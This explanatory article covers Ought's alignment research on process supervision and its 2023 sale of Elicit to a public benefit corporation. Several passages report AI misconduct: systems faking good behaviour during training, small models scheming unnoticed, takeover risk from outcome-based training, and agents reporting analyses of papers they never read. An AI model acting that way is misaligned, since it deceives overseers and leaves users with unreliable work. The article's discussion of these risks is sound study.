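# Ought's 2023 spin-out of Elicit as a company and the reasons given for it

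## Ought's research idea and why a nonprofit built a product, 2017 to mid-2023

Ought is an American nonprofit that studied how people could check the reasoning of AI systems. It meant this research to contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when people can no longer easily check the systems' work. It also built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers. In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, and most of Ought's staff moved there. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. The case interests people who want to know whether a commercial product can support alignment research, partly because Ought's staff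 explained publicly during 2022 why they were building a product and why being a nonprofit helped.

The founders are Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. Stuhlmüller started Ought after a PhD at MIT on programming languages for AI and a postdoc at Stanford. Byun joined from financial technology in 2019, after the two had traded questions in a document of about 50 pages, and became chief operating officer. In an April 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Stuhlmüller said it was fair to call Byun a co-founder because Ought had become so different from what he first set up.

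### Factored cognition and process supervision

Developers can train a machine learning system well when they have a score for it to improve, such as whether a program won a game or a customer clicked. Ought cared about questions that have no such score. Stuhlmüller gave two examples in an early talk, "Should I get this medical procedure?" and "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" The results of such decisions come long after the decision is made, and sometimes never. People could rate the answers instead, but the system would then learn to give answers that people rate highly, which may be good or merely convincing. The more capable the system, the harder it is for raters to tell the difference.

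Ought's response was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small sub-questions that people or models can answer and check separately. In a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, the team gave the example of asking whether a scientific paper describes a double-blind study, in which neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. One large model could read the whole paper and answer yes or no, but that leaves the user little to inspect. A factored system keeps breaking the question into narrower ones until a small model gets one like "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" The small model returns a confidence level and the relevant phrases from the paragraph, and anyone can check its answer by reading that paragraph. The system then combines the small answers into an overall one, and a user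 who distrusts it can look for the step that failed.

Process supervision is the training policy that goes with this. Ought's April 2022 post, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, described a spectrum of systems. At one end are systems built from steps that humans understand and supervise directly. At the other are systems that developers optimise end to end, looking only at the final result. The post used an AI business adviser as an example. The outcome-based version trains a neural network on decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, and rewards whatever raised returns in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and gives that supervisor AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. A hybrid adviser could imitate human choices but use an opaque predictor of long-term returns to pick among options that look about equally good.

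Ought had a near-term and a long-term argument for process-based systems. In the near term, supervising process lets people apply machine learning where outcome data do not exist, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. In the long term, it avoids rewarding a system for gaming the measure of success, which Ought thought could end in catastrophe. Ought also worried about lock-in, because developers find it hard to leave an architecture once they have built around it. It believed this was much more true of outcome-based systems, so it wanted the field to push for process-based ones early.

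Stuhlmüller described the catastrophic case in the August 2022 session. He cited an essay in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the easiest route to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover. He thought her argument rested on the assumption that developers optimise the entire system on one feedback signal, usually human ratings. With such a signal, developers cannot tell a system with the right intent from one that fakes good behaviour during training. Ought planned to avoid training a system's parts jointly. Developers would build larger systems from small models that they know do the right thing, so that confidence in the whole comes from reasoning about the parts as well as from test scores. He called this "interpretability-by-construction". He conceded that nobody would manage without end-to-end training altogether, since much of machine learning's power comes from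 it, and claimed only that less of it would help.

The idea was not Ought's alone. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky cited Stuhlmüller and Byun's post when he wrote about it but had got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also sat on Ought's board. Larger laboratories also took an interest. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared reward models, which score another model's work, and found the one trained on feedback about each step much more reliable than the one trained on final answers. This is good evidence for the method in mathematics, but these problems have answers one can look up, and Ought's argument was about questions without such answers. OpenAI said it did not know how far the result would apply to other fields.

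### People standing in for machines

When Ought began, no language model could do this sort of reasoning, so people did it. In the set-up Byun described to Latent Space, one participant read a large body of text and played a superintelligent system, while a second saw much less of the text and had to evaluate the first one's work. The limit on reading stood in for a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In 2018 and 2019, Ought was simulating a future in which an AI has read far more than its human overseer, and asking whether the overseer can still judge what it produces. Ought's *Updates* lists a technical report from this line of work, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, on experiments that broke the evaluation of structured arguments into pieces.

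Looking back on these experiments in August 2022, Stuhlmüller said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. The team had to decide whether participants should factor their reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team often could not tell whether factored cognition had failed or whether a simpler version of the task would have tested it better. He described the findings as brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use. He thought other alignment researchers underrated this obstacle.

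Ought began using language models gradually. Stuhlmüller started experimenting with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, while Byun kept telling him he was wasting his time on a toy. Byun now says Stuhlmüller was right. The first version of Elicit was a forecasting tool. Ought introduced it as a way for forecasters to build probability distributions, track their beliefs over time and collaborate, and planned to automate the work step by step. Ought also wrote Ergo, a programming library for combining forecasts from models with human judgement. Through this work, the team concluded that forecasters mostly lacked good research and reasoning to put into their forecasts, and that better forecasting software would not provide them. At the start of 2021 the team decided to build a product, and over that year Elicit became a tool for reviewing scientific literature.

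### The nonprofit form and the people who paid for it

Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that he chose a nonprofit after ruling out academia and a startup. He thought academics had trouble building useful tools because they cannot hire great engineers and they work from one paper to the next. He tried a startup for a while but found it too early, since one could have founded an AI company then, but probably not the kind that later became possible. So he set up a nonprofit lab to do research until people better understood how to put thinking into machines. Ought gave a matching reason at the time on an old research page, where it described itself as "somewhere between a research lab and a startup" and wrote that it had incorporated as a nonprofit "so we can afford to take the long view".

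Both reasons are about time, and neither is that the profit motive would damage the research. Anyone who accepted them as stated in 2018 should have expected the nonprofit form to become much less useful once the technology was ready to sell. The interview took place after the separation, so hindsight may have made its account neater, but the research page was written before the separation.

The founder, Stuhlmüller, kept control of Ought under the nonprofit form. According to Siviq's *Ought Inc*, which reproduces the tax return for the year to February 2023, he was the organisation's sole member, with the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. The other two directors were Christiano and Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. Ought's conflict-of-interest policy required the board to decide without the interested person in the room.

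Philanthropy covered almost the entire cost. The first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, which recommended $525,000 in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* explains that the funder thought the research area important and neglected, saw some small signs that Ought was well run, and trusted Christiano, who was excited by the plan. Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on Ought's board and was making his own grant to Ought, so much of the early confidence rested on one person's judgement. The funder already expected Ought to move towards applications if the research went well, but it intended to judge Ought by its research and said that other measures of success mattered less at that stage.

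Two renewals followed. *Ought — General Support (2019)*, from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, lists $1,000,000 over two years from November 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists another $1,593,333 in January 2020 for research on factored cognition. Ought announced $3.8 million in donations, including both grants, $900,000 from Christiano, and $150,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

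Ought's biggest gift came after it turned to building a product. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Ought* lists $5 million from the Future Fund as of July 2022, citing the fund's own record of its grants. It also lists nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, but Ought very probably received the money. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a summary of the organisation's tax filings, shows contributions of $5,002,325 in the year to February 2023, against $766,287 the year before. The public copy of the return withholds donors' names, but no other source seems likely for a sum so close to $5 million.

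It is less clear whether Ought kept it. FTX's bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits that had received its donations, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post on the bankruptcy examiner's findings. The public record doesn't show whether Ought was among them. Ought's net assets did fall by about $3.75 million in the following year, and its operating loss accounts for only $250,295 of that. But that was also the year of the sale, and ProPublica's summary figures don't show what caused the other $3.5 million of the decline.

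### The case for a product

Ought argued for Elicit in an April 2022 post, *Ought's theory of change*. Its mission by then was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning", and it set two tests of success for Elicit. Elicit should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, by helping experts go further and by making good reasoning easier for everyone else. It should also work as a large-scale machine learning system built on steps that humans understand, so that the field could learn about safe designs from it. Ought thought researchers were the right first users because they care about how a conclusion was reached and because progress elsewhere depends on good research.

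A commenter asked whether Ought had considered playing down the commercially successful product and concentrating on safe design. Ought replied that as a nonprofit it had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product", and would pursue commercial success only so far as that furthered aligned reasoning. Unlike the argument about the long view, this defence of the nonprofit form is that nobody can insist on the product when it conflicts with the research. Ought also said in the same reply that a widely adopted product would be the best outcome.

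In August someone asked more bluntly why this was better than working directly on alignment. Stuhlmüller said that different teams should try different things, and did not claim that Ought's approach was better in general. He said Ought's agenda happened to suit a product because it depends on people who care about reasoning steps and want to apply them to hard problems. He doubted Ought would have had a product at all if it had been working on another well-known alignment problem, how to extract information that a model holds but leaves out of its answers. He also admitted that the team liked building things.

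His more substantial reasons grew out of the earlier experiments. Researchers with a plan for deployment know which tasks to study. If Elicit must soon judge the methods of a clinical trial, the team no longer has to guess whether film reviews are a fair test. Alignment research will also have to move from theory to practice at some point. Researchers can finish the theory first and implement it afterwards, or develop the two together so that each constrains the other. Stuhlmüller saw merits in both approaches, but thought some groups should develop theory and practice together, especially if powerful AI was coming soon.

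The team also gave a more ambitious answer in the same session. They said alignment researchers already knew many things to avoid but lacked alternatives that were both safer than the prevailing approach and able to compete with it. Elicit was meant to prove that such an alternative exists, so that other developers would adopt the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". Byun added in the 2024 interview that a researcher who publishes a result depends on somebody else to put it into a product, whereas a team with its own product can do that directly.

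The argument from self-interest is hard to reconcile with the reply about having no obligation to succeed. If the safety benefit is supposed to spread because rivals copy successful products, then Elicit has to succeed by the standards rivals care about, including users and revenue, and commercial success becomes part of the alignment plan. Ought does not seem to have remarked on this in 2022. By November it was presenting the product as a reason to join. Its post *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) widened an earlier call for engineers in AI safety, addressing web developers, designers, product managers and founders, and argued that building products and testing ideas in them was among the best ways to affect AI safety.

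### What could go wrong

After giving his reasons, Stuhlmüller listed the risks, starting with the conflict between research and product goals. An impressive research demonstration might be of no use to anyone that year, while the feature users wanted most might teach nothing new about alignment. On the research side, the models of 2022 made this worse because they were barely good enough to replace the crowd workers of the earlier experiments, which limited what Ought could learn from them. On the product side, the best fix for some problems might be just to use a bigger model. He judged that combining the two had been good for Ought on balance, with the product grounding the research and the research improving the product, but he could easily imagine teams for which it would do net harm. He added that Ought would probably have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit".

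He gave no argument for that sentence, which was only one remark in a long answer, but its meaning is clear enough in context. He had just described choices between helping users and learning about alignment, and an organisation that depends on its customers' money always has a reason to favour users. He made the remark thirteen months before the sale.

The second risk was that the team would be too attached to its own solution and break tasks into pieces even when that did not help the user. He worried about this less, because finding out where decomposition is useful was part of the research. Commenters raised other risks, including misuse and the possibility that Elicit would speed up AI development. He thought Ought could monitor and restrict what people did with the tool, and that misuse was more tractable than alignment because it resembled problems people already dealt with.

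The most searching objection in the session was to the research idea itself: splitting a task among many small models gives no reason to expect those models to be aligned, and if some technique can make an opaque small model safe, it could be applied to the opaque large one without decomposition. Stuhlmüller answered that a smaller model is less likely to be scheming without anyone noticing, and that researchers can more easily work out what goes on inside it. He also said that a narrower task is easier to specify, so developers can collect plenty of feedback on exactly the cases the model will meet and can deliberately attack the model to find its faults. Whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, for example, is a narrow enough question for this, while whether a government should approve a drug is too broad.

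That is a fair reply to the question about small models, as long as the models stay small. It is a weaker answer to the commenter's other worry, that the assembled system might be extremely good at pursuing something its users never meant, since a set of correct small answers can still serve a badly chosen plan. Stuhlmüller said Ought's case did not rest on Elicit only giving advice, because for a very capable AI there is little difference between advising and acting. The reply also runs into the first risk on his own list. The safety argument depends on using small models for narrow tasks, but he had said that a larger model might sometimes be the best way to improve the product. Ought could refuse to switch to a larger model as long as it did not need the customers.

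### Users and money before the separation

Elicit grew quickly in 2022. Ought reported about 1,500 monthly users in April. By August, according to Byun, more than 45,000 people had tried it and roughly 10,000 used it each month, with all of the growth coming by word of mouth. Byun also said that users estimated they saved one to two hours a week, and expected Ought to run a more formal evaluation at some point, perhaps a randomised trial.

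Ought's revenue plans were tentative. It was experimenting with donations from individual researchers who used Elicit, and Byun said it might launch more commercial spin-off products, such as an interface for research organisations to run Elicit on their own documents. Byun agreed with a questioner that willingness to pay is one of the best signs of value, but wanted to balance financial sustainability against keeping the tool accessible.

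Ought's product was far from covering its costs. According to Siviq, Ought earned $4,000 from its programmes in the year to February 2023 and spent $3.12 million, twice as much as the year before. Information technology alone cost $1.13 million. Net assets at the end of that year were $5.7 million, enough for a little under two years at the same rate of spending if Ought could keep all of it. Another grant, of $358,000 for general support, was recommended in July 2023, two months before Elicit belonged to a company. Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) describes the recipient as a "product-driven research lab" that was building Elicit and arguing for process supervision.

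## The September 2023 separation and the reasons given for it

Ought changed its leadership before the sale to the new company. According to ProPublica, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, joined the board in May 2023. Stuhlmüller left his posts as director and chief executive in August, and Evans became the unpaid chief executive. The buyer, Elicit Research, PBC, existed by 12 September, the date of the Elicit *Privacy Policy* (2023) that names it. On 25 September the company announced the separation and its first investors.

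### The terms of the sale

Ought's board described the sale in a short statement. Evans, Christiano and Cotton-Barratt, who decided to sell, wrote that they had no conflicts of interest in the new company, that nonprofit lawyers had advised them, and that they had used an independent valuation of the intellectual property. They also wrote that Ought now held an equity stake in Elicit. The stake was presumably some or all of the payment, but the board did not say so. Neither Ought's statement nor Elicit's announcement gives the price, the valuation, the valuer's name or the size of the stake.

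Charity law explains most of these precautions. An American charity has no owners, and its earnings must not enrich private individuals. Suppose a charity's chief executive starts a company that buys the charity's software for $100,000 when it is worth $1 million. The company gains $900,000 that donors meant for a charitable purpose. *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, part of the manual of the IRS, the US tax authority, covers such cases. The IRS can impose a tax, revoke the charity's tax-exempt status, or both.

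Stuhlmüller had run Ought until the month before, so he would very likely count as an insider under the law. A charity can protect itself by following the steps in the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*. People without a conflict must approve the deal in advance, rely on suitable comparison data and promptly record how they decided. The IRS then presumes that the charity got fair market value, although it can still bring evidence against the price. The board's account closely fits the first two steps, and the third is internal paperwork that a public statement would hardly mention. The account is decent evidence of a careful procedure but little evidence that the price was right, because Elicit had earned almost nothing by February 2023 and any valuation must have rested mainly on guesses about its future.

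Stuhlmüller's part in the approval is less clear. The return for the year to February 2023, which Siviq reproduces, still listed him as Ought's sole member. If he kept that position through the summer, he chose Cotton-Barratt as a director and had a vote on selling to a company he had co-founded. He may equally have given it up along with his other posts. The board did not mention a member's vote. Ought's conflict-of-interest policy required directors to collect data on whether such a deal was fair, and suggested investigating alternatives. The board's statement did not discuss any alternatives, such as licensing the software to the company or keeping control of the company as a subsidiary.

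### The seed round

The new company raised $9 million in seed funding. Elicit named Fifty Years, a fund that specialises in young science and engineering companies, as the lead investor. Basis Set, Illusian, Mythos and Julian also invested. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and co-founders of GitHub and Dropbox. Elicit said its individual investors had expertise in AI alignment, startups and research.

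Donors gave Ought $13.2 million in the six years to February 2023, according to ProPublica's figures. Investors had put about two-thirds of that amount into Elicit in a single round. Elicit reported over 200,000 users a month, up from roughly 10,000 in August 2022. The company planned to spend the money on the product and a larger team, and was hiring product managers and software engineers.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

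Elicit's *Terms of Service for Authorized Users* (2025) apply California law to disputes with users, but this does not show where Elicit is incorporated, because a company can choose another state's law for its contracts. Delaware is the most likely state, since most venture-backed American startups incorporate there and Ought was a Delaware corporation. Neither the terms nor the 2023 announcement quotes the public benefit named in the company's charter.

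If Elicit is a Delaware company, the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The directors decide how to weigh these. They owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so someone who gave Ought money for the sake of alignment could not use this provision to hold Elicit's directors to the mission. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty if together they own at least 2% of the shares, under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*.

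The reporting duties are light too. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, such a company must report on its social goals only to its stockholders, and only every two years. It doesn't need an outside body to certify its progress.

The legal form may matter most if someone wants to buy Elicit. When an ordinary corporation is up for sale, its directors may have to focus on getting the highest price reasonably available. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), a Delaware court explained that the standard for directors of public benefit corporations is "slightly different" because they have to balance other interests against the price. Elicit's directors would therefore have some room to refuse a higher bidder who planned to abandon the mission.

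With 2% or more of Elicit's shares, Ought could sue if the directors ignored the company's public benefit, and as a charity it would have a reason to. The protection this gives alignment research depends on the charter's wording. A benefit such as "better scientific research" would cover making the product more accurate, but might not cover alignment experiments that don't improve it. The board presented Ought's stake only as a financial asset and did not mention a seat on Elicit's board or a veto over changes to the mission.

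### The board's two reasons

The board's first reason was that a separate company could raise money and grow, which the board considered the best way to pursue Ought's mission. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so Ought had to rely on donors. Its reserves would have lasted less than two years, and the Future Fund, probably its largest donor, had collapsed. The board did not mention these circumstances, but they make its reason easy to believe.

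The board defined the shared mission as ensuring that progress in machine learning helps people reach good answers to challenging questions. It added that there may be good reason for this capability to stay "as advanced as technologically feasible" at all times. The board did not elaborate, but one plausible reading is that AI systems may become better at acting or persuading faster than they become better at helping people think, so tools for reasoning have to keep pace. That would be a safety argument for raising money, since keeping pace with the best models is expensive. It is also in some tension with the earlier safety argument for building Elicit out of small models with narrow tasks.

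The board's statement did not use the word "alignment". Less than three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a summary of its grant to Ought that mentioned avoiding "alignment risks" by supervising how AI systems work. The board's statement was short, and the board may still have cared about alignment, but the reasons it gave publicly concerned a capability and money.

The second reason was that the board thought the sale was financially prudent for Ought itself, because of the value of its stake in the new company. This makes sense if a small part of a well-funded company is worth more than all of a product whose owner cannot afford to develop it. The board did not give the numbers needed to tell whether this was true of Elicit, but a hypothetical example can show what the stake might return.

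In this hypothetical example, Ought owns 10% of Elicit just after the seed round. Elicit later issues new shares to investors, which make up 20% of the enlarged company. Ought keeps the same number of shares, but its stake is diluted to 10% × 0.80 = 8%. Elicit sells a further 15% in another round, which leaves Ought with 8% × 0.85 = 6.8%. If a buyer then pays $300 million for Elicit, Ought receives $20.4 million, enough for about six and a half years at its old rate of $3.12 million a year.

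A lower price could leave Ought with nothing. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If they had put in $60 million and the company sold for $50 million, they would take all of it. Ought would receive money only if it also held preferred shares, and the board did not say which kind it holds. With either kind, Ought can use the stake to fund research only once it sells shares or the company pays a dividend, which may take many years.

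### Ought's accounts after the sale

The price is unclear from Ought's tax filings. ProPublica's summary for the year to February 2024, which includes the sale, shows no revenue from sales of assets. This is surprising, because Ought had valued its intangible assets at only $9,922 a year earlier, so selling the software for any large sum should have produced a gain. The payment may be recorded under another heading. Programme revenue rose from $4,000 to $795,267, which could include users' subscriptions, fees from the new company or part of the price.

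According to the summary, Ought's total assets in February 2024 were $1.96 million, so it cannot have recorded its stake at more than that in its accounts. A buyer might have paid much more for the shares.

The unexplained fall of about $3.5 million in Ought's net assets that year may come from items that Form 990, the tax form, doesn't count as revenue or expenses, such as investment losses on assets a charity still holds and corrections to earlier years. These items might include a donation returned to FTX's bankruptcy estate or an adjustment connected with the sale.

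Siviq's figures for the following year, which ended in February 2025, are stranger. They show revenue of $8,185,576, expenses of only $43,510, and year-end net assets of $10.1 million. Siviq gives no source for the revenue. A rise in the value of shares that Ought still held would not normally count as revenue on this form. The totals could reflect a large gift, late recording of the 2023 sale, or a sale of some of Ought's Elicit shares around the time of the company's 2025 funding round.

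The full returns may contain the answer. A charity that disposes of more than a quarter of its net assets reports this on the IRS's *Schedule N (Form 990)* (2024), along with the assets' fair market value and how it determined that value. ProPublica's summary figures do not include that schedule.

The accounts show much more clearly that Ought's activity has almost stopped. In its statement, the board had expected operations to be minimal for the next few years and said Ought might resume if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. By February 2025 Ought's net assets were nearly twice what they had been before the sale, although it could not readily spend them if they consisted mostly of Elicit shares. Ought had not updated its description of itself, and Charity Navigator, which draws on the return for fiscal 2025, still describes it as "currently building Elicit".

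### The founders' explanation

The founders described the change as minor. Byun told Latent Space in April 2024 that it was "really not that eventful", because Ought had already been releasing product updates every week as a nonprofit. This is credible as a description of the daily work, since Elicit's blog says the company began launching a new feature nearly every week in 2021, when it was still part of Ought. In the same interview, Stuhlmüller said the approach was still to build a structure around powerful models so that people could put them to good use, but that suitable models now existed.

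According to Byun, Elicit chose the public benefit form to make it explicit that the company had a mission. Elicit expected to make a lot of money but would be "opinionated about how we make money", choosing ways that fit the mission. Byun did not expect this to cost much, because Elicit would make no money if it were a bad product that failed to help people discover the truth. The company later made a related argument about "alignment windfalls", its term for investments that help alignment and raise profit within about a year.

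Byun's argument works when customers can tell a sound answer from one that is only plausible. Ought began with the worry that people often can't, and that the problem gets worse as AI systems improve. A company whose customers can't check its answers could do well by selling convincing ones, whether or not they are sound. Elicit tries to prevent this by making answers easier to check. Byun said that it links answers to the supporting passages in papers and flags low-confidence answers. Many of its customers are researchers, who have professional reasons to check.

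So the argument is fairly strong for accuracy in literature reviews but weaker for research that mostly benefits other people. If Elicit discovered something about process supervision that every AI developer could use, its customers would have little reason to pay for the work.

Neither Byun nor the board addressed Stuhlmüller's August 2022 remark that Ought would probably have a harder time making good choices as a for-profit. The founders also discussed the change on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Its show notes label a passage of about two minutes "Nonprofit to for-profit" but do not summarise it.

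The sale is consistent with Stuhlmüller's earlier remark, so he may not have changed his mind. He originally started a nonprofit because the technology was not ready, and by 2023 it was. He had also said only that good choices would be harder for a company. A person could believe that and still prefer a company to a nonprofit that cannot pay for the work. Neither the board's statement nor Byun's interview includes this argument. The public benefit form would address only part of the concern. It allows directors to put alignment research ahead of revenue, but they still have to pay for that research with money from customers and investors.

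## What the company did with the research agenda, 2024 to 2026

In a post of 11 October 2023, soon after the separation, Elicit said it would contribute to AI safety by strengthening epistemics, meaning people's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well, and by pioneering process supervision. It added that it built its product with process supervision to avoid introducing new risks. Strengthening epistemics is close to the mission the board had described, but almost any good research tool would serve that aim. Process supervision is specific to Ought's agenda, so it is the better test of whether the company continued that agenda.

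### Customers and money

Latent Space reported in April 2024 that Elicit had passed $1 million in annualised revenue four months after launch. That is about a third of what Ought spent in the year to February 2023.

In February 2025 Elicit announced that it had raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. Spark Capital and Footwork led the round, and three of the seed investors also took part. Elicit reported more than 400,000 monthly users, twice as many as in 2023, and planned to expand beyond academic research.

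Elicit expanded mainly into the drug industry. Its *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from its April investor update, reports agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Radically Better Reasoning* in June, host Nathan Labenz put the number at seven of the top 20 life sciences companies. According to Byun, academics are still the largest group of users. Drug companies use Elicit to rank possible targets for new drugs, and later to show regulators and insurers that a drug is worth its price.

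Elicit wrote in the investor update that it could not start with problems that lacked good revenue potential, so its first problems had to be "analogous or adjacent" to the ones it ultimately cared about. It chose health economics, which uses trials, economic models and patient records to estimate whether a drug is cost-effective. Such estimates are hard to check, and producing them takes reasoning across science, economics and regulation, as many policy questions do. But Elicit conceded that the work is largely about persuading authorities to accept a drug, and that it isn't central to managing the arrival of advanced AI.

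An outsider can't yet tell this plan from mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its founding purpose, because both start with serving paying customers. Elicit's next steps would show the difference. It told investors that it wanted to build relationships in government and policy earlier than a company normally would, and that this would take a lot of money.

### A programming language for reasoning

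In 2024 and early 2025 Elicit automated literature reviews as a fixed sequence of steps: search, summarise, screen, extract, write. The sequence was easy to check but inflexible. Meanwhile the leading AI developers released agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. The developers usually hid the models' full reasoning from users. Elicit began rebuilding its product around agents in March or April 2025.

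The company's solution was a small programming language. A frontier model reads the user's question and writes a program in this language, whose commands are set reasoning steps, such as screening a list of papers against a criterion or extracting the same fact from each one. Elicit's software then runs the program and calls other models, often smaller ones, to do each step. If the program requires a check for liver damage in 10,000 papers, the software makes all 10,000 checks, and the agent cannot stop after 40 and write its summary. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that document number 5 gets the same process as number 9,999, and that no other model could guarantee this.

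Elicit's system keeps much of Ought's 2022 design, since the work still consists of narrow steps that a person can inspect. The main change is in the model that plans the work. Ought had hoped to build large systems from small models it had reason to trust, whereas Elicit now relies on large models that other companies trained, mostly on outcomes. It still fine-tunes some models, but mainly to make them cheaper to run at scale. So Elicit supervises how the models' work is organised but has little influence over how developers train them. The software can guarantee that every paper gets the same check, but the check may still return a wrong answer, and the program may be a poor plan for the user's question.

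Stuhlmüller gave an informal example of the problem the language is meant to solve. A couple of days before the interview, Elicit had told Claude, ChatGPT and its own agent to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity risks of a type of cancer drug. It then asked how many papers they had actually analysed. He said the typical reply was "I did not analyze 100 papers." He blamed training that rewards a report for looking finished, whether or not the model had read the papers.

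One anecdote from a competitor is weak evidence. Stuhlmüller gave no counts for any of the three systems, including Elicit's, and did not say how often the team ran the test. The models' admissions are also doubtful evidence, because he said in the same interview that models readily revise their estimates when a user challenges them. A log of the files each agent opened would be much better evidence.

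### Certificates of reasoning

Stuhlmüller thinks logs of this kind are an important and underrated way to check a model. People often can't see a model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and may not be able to trust it when they can. But they can see its tool calls, the requests it makes to open a file or run a search. They can therefore tell from the log if a model judged a study's conclusions without opening the methods section.

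Stuhlmüller would like to go further and have models attach certificates of reasoning to their answers, so that a reader can check the reasoning without having watched it happen. A formal proof does this in mathematics. In less exact fields, a certificate might list the sources a model consulted and explain how its conclusion would change with different inputs. Stuhlmüller considers the idea very underdeveloped outside mathematics, partly because writing certificates would have been too much work for people.

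If someone asks whether any paper refutes a claim, a "yes" is easy to check because the model can produce the paper. A "no" is much harder to certify, because the model has to show that its search would have found such a paper if one existed. Literature reviews are full of questions like this, which helps explain why Elicit still cares about process.

Ought had also run into problems with checking every step. Around 2021 it built ICE, a tool that displayed everything a language-model program had done. Byun said the team learned that reading the steps in order was an inefficient way to find mistakes and didn't scale, and that it was often better to test whether the conclusions were consistent with one another and how much they changed when an input changed.

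Stuhlmüller now regards the choice between checking the process and checking the outcome as an open question, whereas in 2022 Ought wanted the whole field to move towards process-based systems. He also distinguished between finding mistakes in an already trained model and rewarding a model for passing checks. Partial checks can help with the first, but the second requires much better ones because the model will learn to exploit any gaps. Elicit is working on the first problem, while Ought's long-term worry about AI takeover concerned the second.

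### Accuracy in independent studies

Byun defended forming the company by arguing that it would make no money if its product failed to help people find the truth, so accuracy is a fair test of it. In independent evaluations, Elicit has done much worse at literature search than at data extraction.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave Elicit the questions from four recent reviews in February and March 2025. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them. On average, it ended up with 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for the original reviewers. It also found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had missed. About 42% of the papers Elicit included were relevant, compared with under 8% of those the reviewers' searches returned, but this comparison favors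 Elicit because its papers had already been screened and the reviewers' search results had not.

The company's figures are far higher. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and other staff of Pfizer and Elicit, compared the product with reviews from Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical reviews. Search found 95.0% of the studies included in 888 reviews. In smaller samples, screening kept 96.9% of relevant papers at the abstract stage and 99.5% at the full-text stage. If errors at each stage are independent, the workflow would keep 0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995, or about 92%, of the relevant studies.

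Lau and Golder's counts allow a rough comparison by stage. The original reviews included 195 papers. Elicit's search found 104 of them (53%), and its screening kept 70 of those 104 (67%). Some of the gap between the two evaluations must be real improvement, since the product changed a great deal between them and can now gather up to 40,000 papers for a review instead of 500.

Some of it may come from the method. Tang and colleagues counted only studies that had a working digital identifier. Their abstract does not give the number of papers each search returned, and a longer list will usually include more of the right ones. Lau and Golder chose very recent reviews so that these could not have been in the underlying model's training data. Tang and colleagues mention no such precaution in their abstract. A fair test would repeat Lau and Golder's method on the current product.

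Data extraction means copying facts, such as the number of participants or the size of an effect, from papers into a table. In 2025 Elicit reported that its extraction was 94% accurate when a language model compared the output with 128 vetted answers. It also reported 99.4% accuracy in a check by a customer, the German consultancy VDI/VDE. Tang and colleagues reported 95.6%.

Independent studies mostly found somewhat lower accuracy:

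- Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested 30 articles in July 2024. Elicit found 92% of the data and ChatGPT 89%, which was not a significant difference. Elicit's figure fell to 77% for the results each review cared about most.
- Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, checked 602 data points from 43 studies. Elicit got 81.4% right and human reviewers 86.7%, again not a significant difference. Whenever the two agreed, they were right.
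- Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, used 20 randomised trials in August and September 2024. Only 4.3% of Elicit's entries deviated from the human ones, but 45.7% left out something important. For the effects of the treatment, 19 of 20 entries were incomplete.

The studies reached different results partly because they treated omissions differently. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an entry with one missing item as a success, while Bianchi and colleagues put incomplete entries in a separate category. Together, the studies suggest that Elicit seldom gave wrong information but often gave too little, especially about results.

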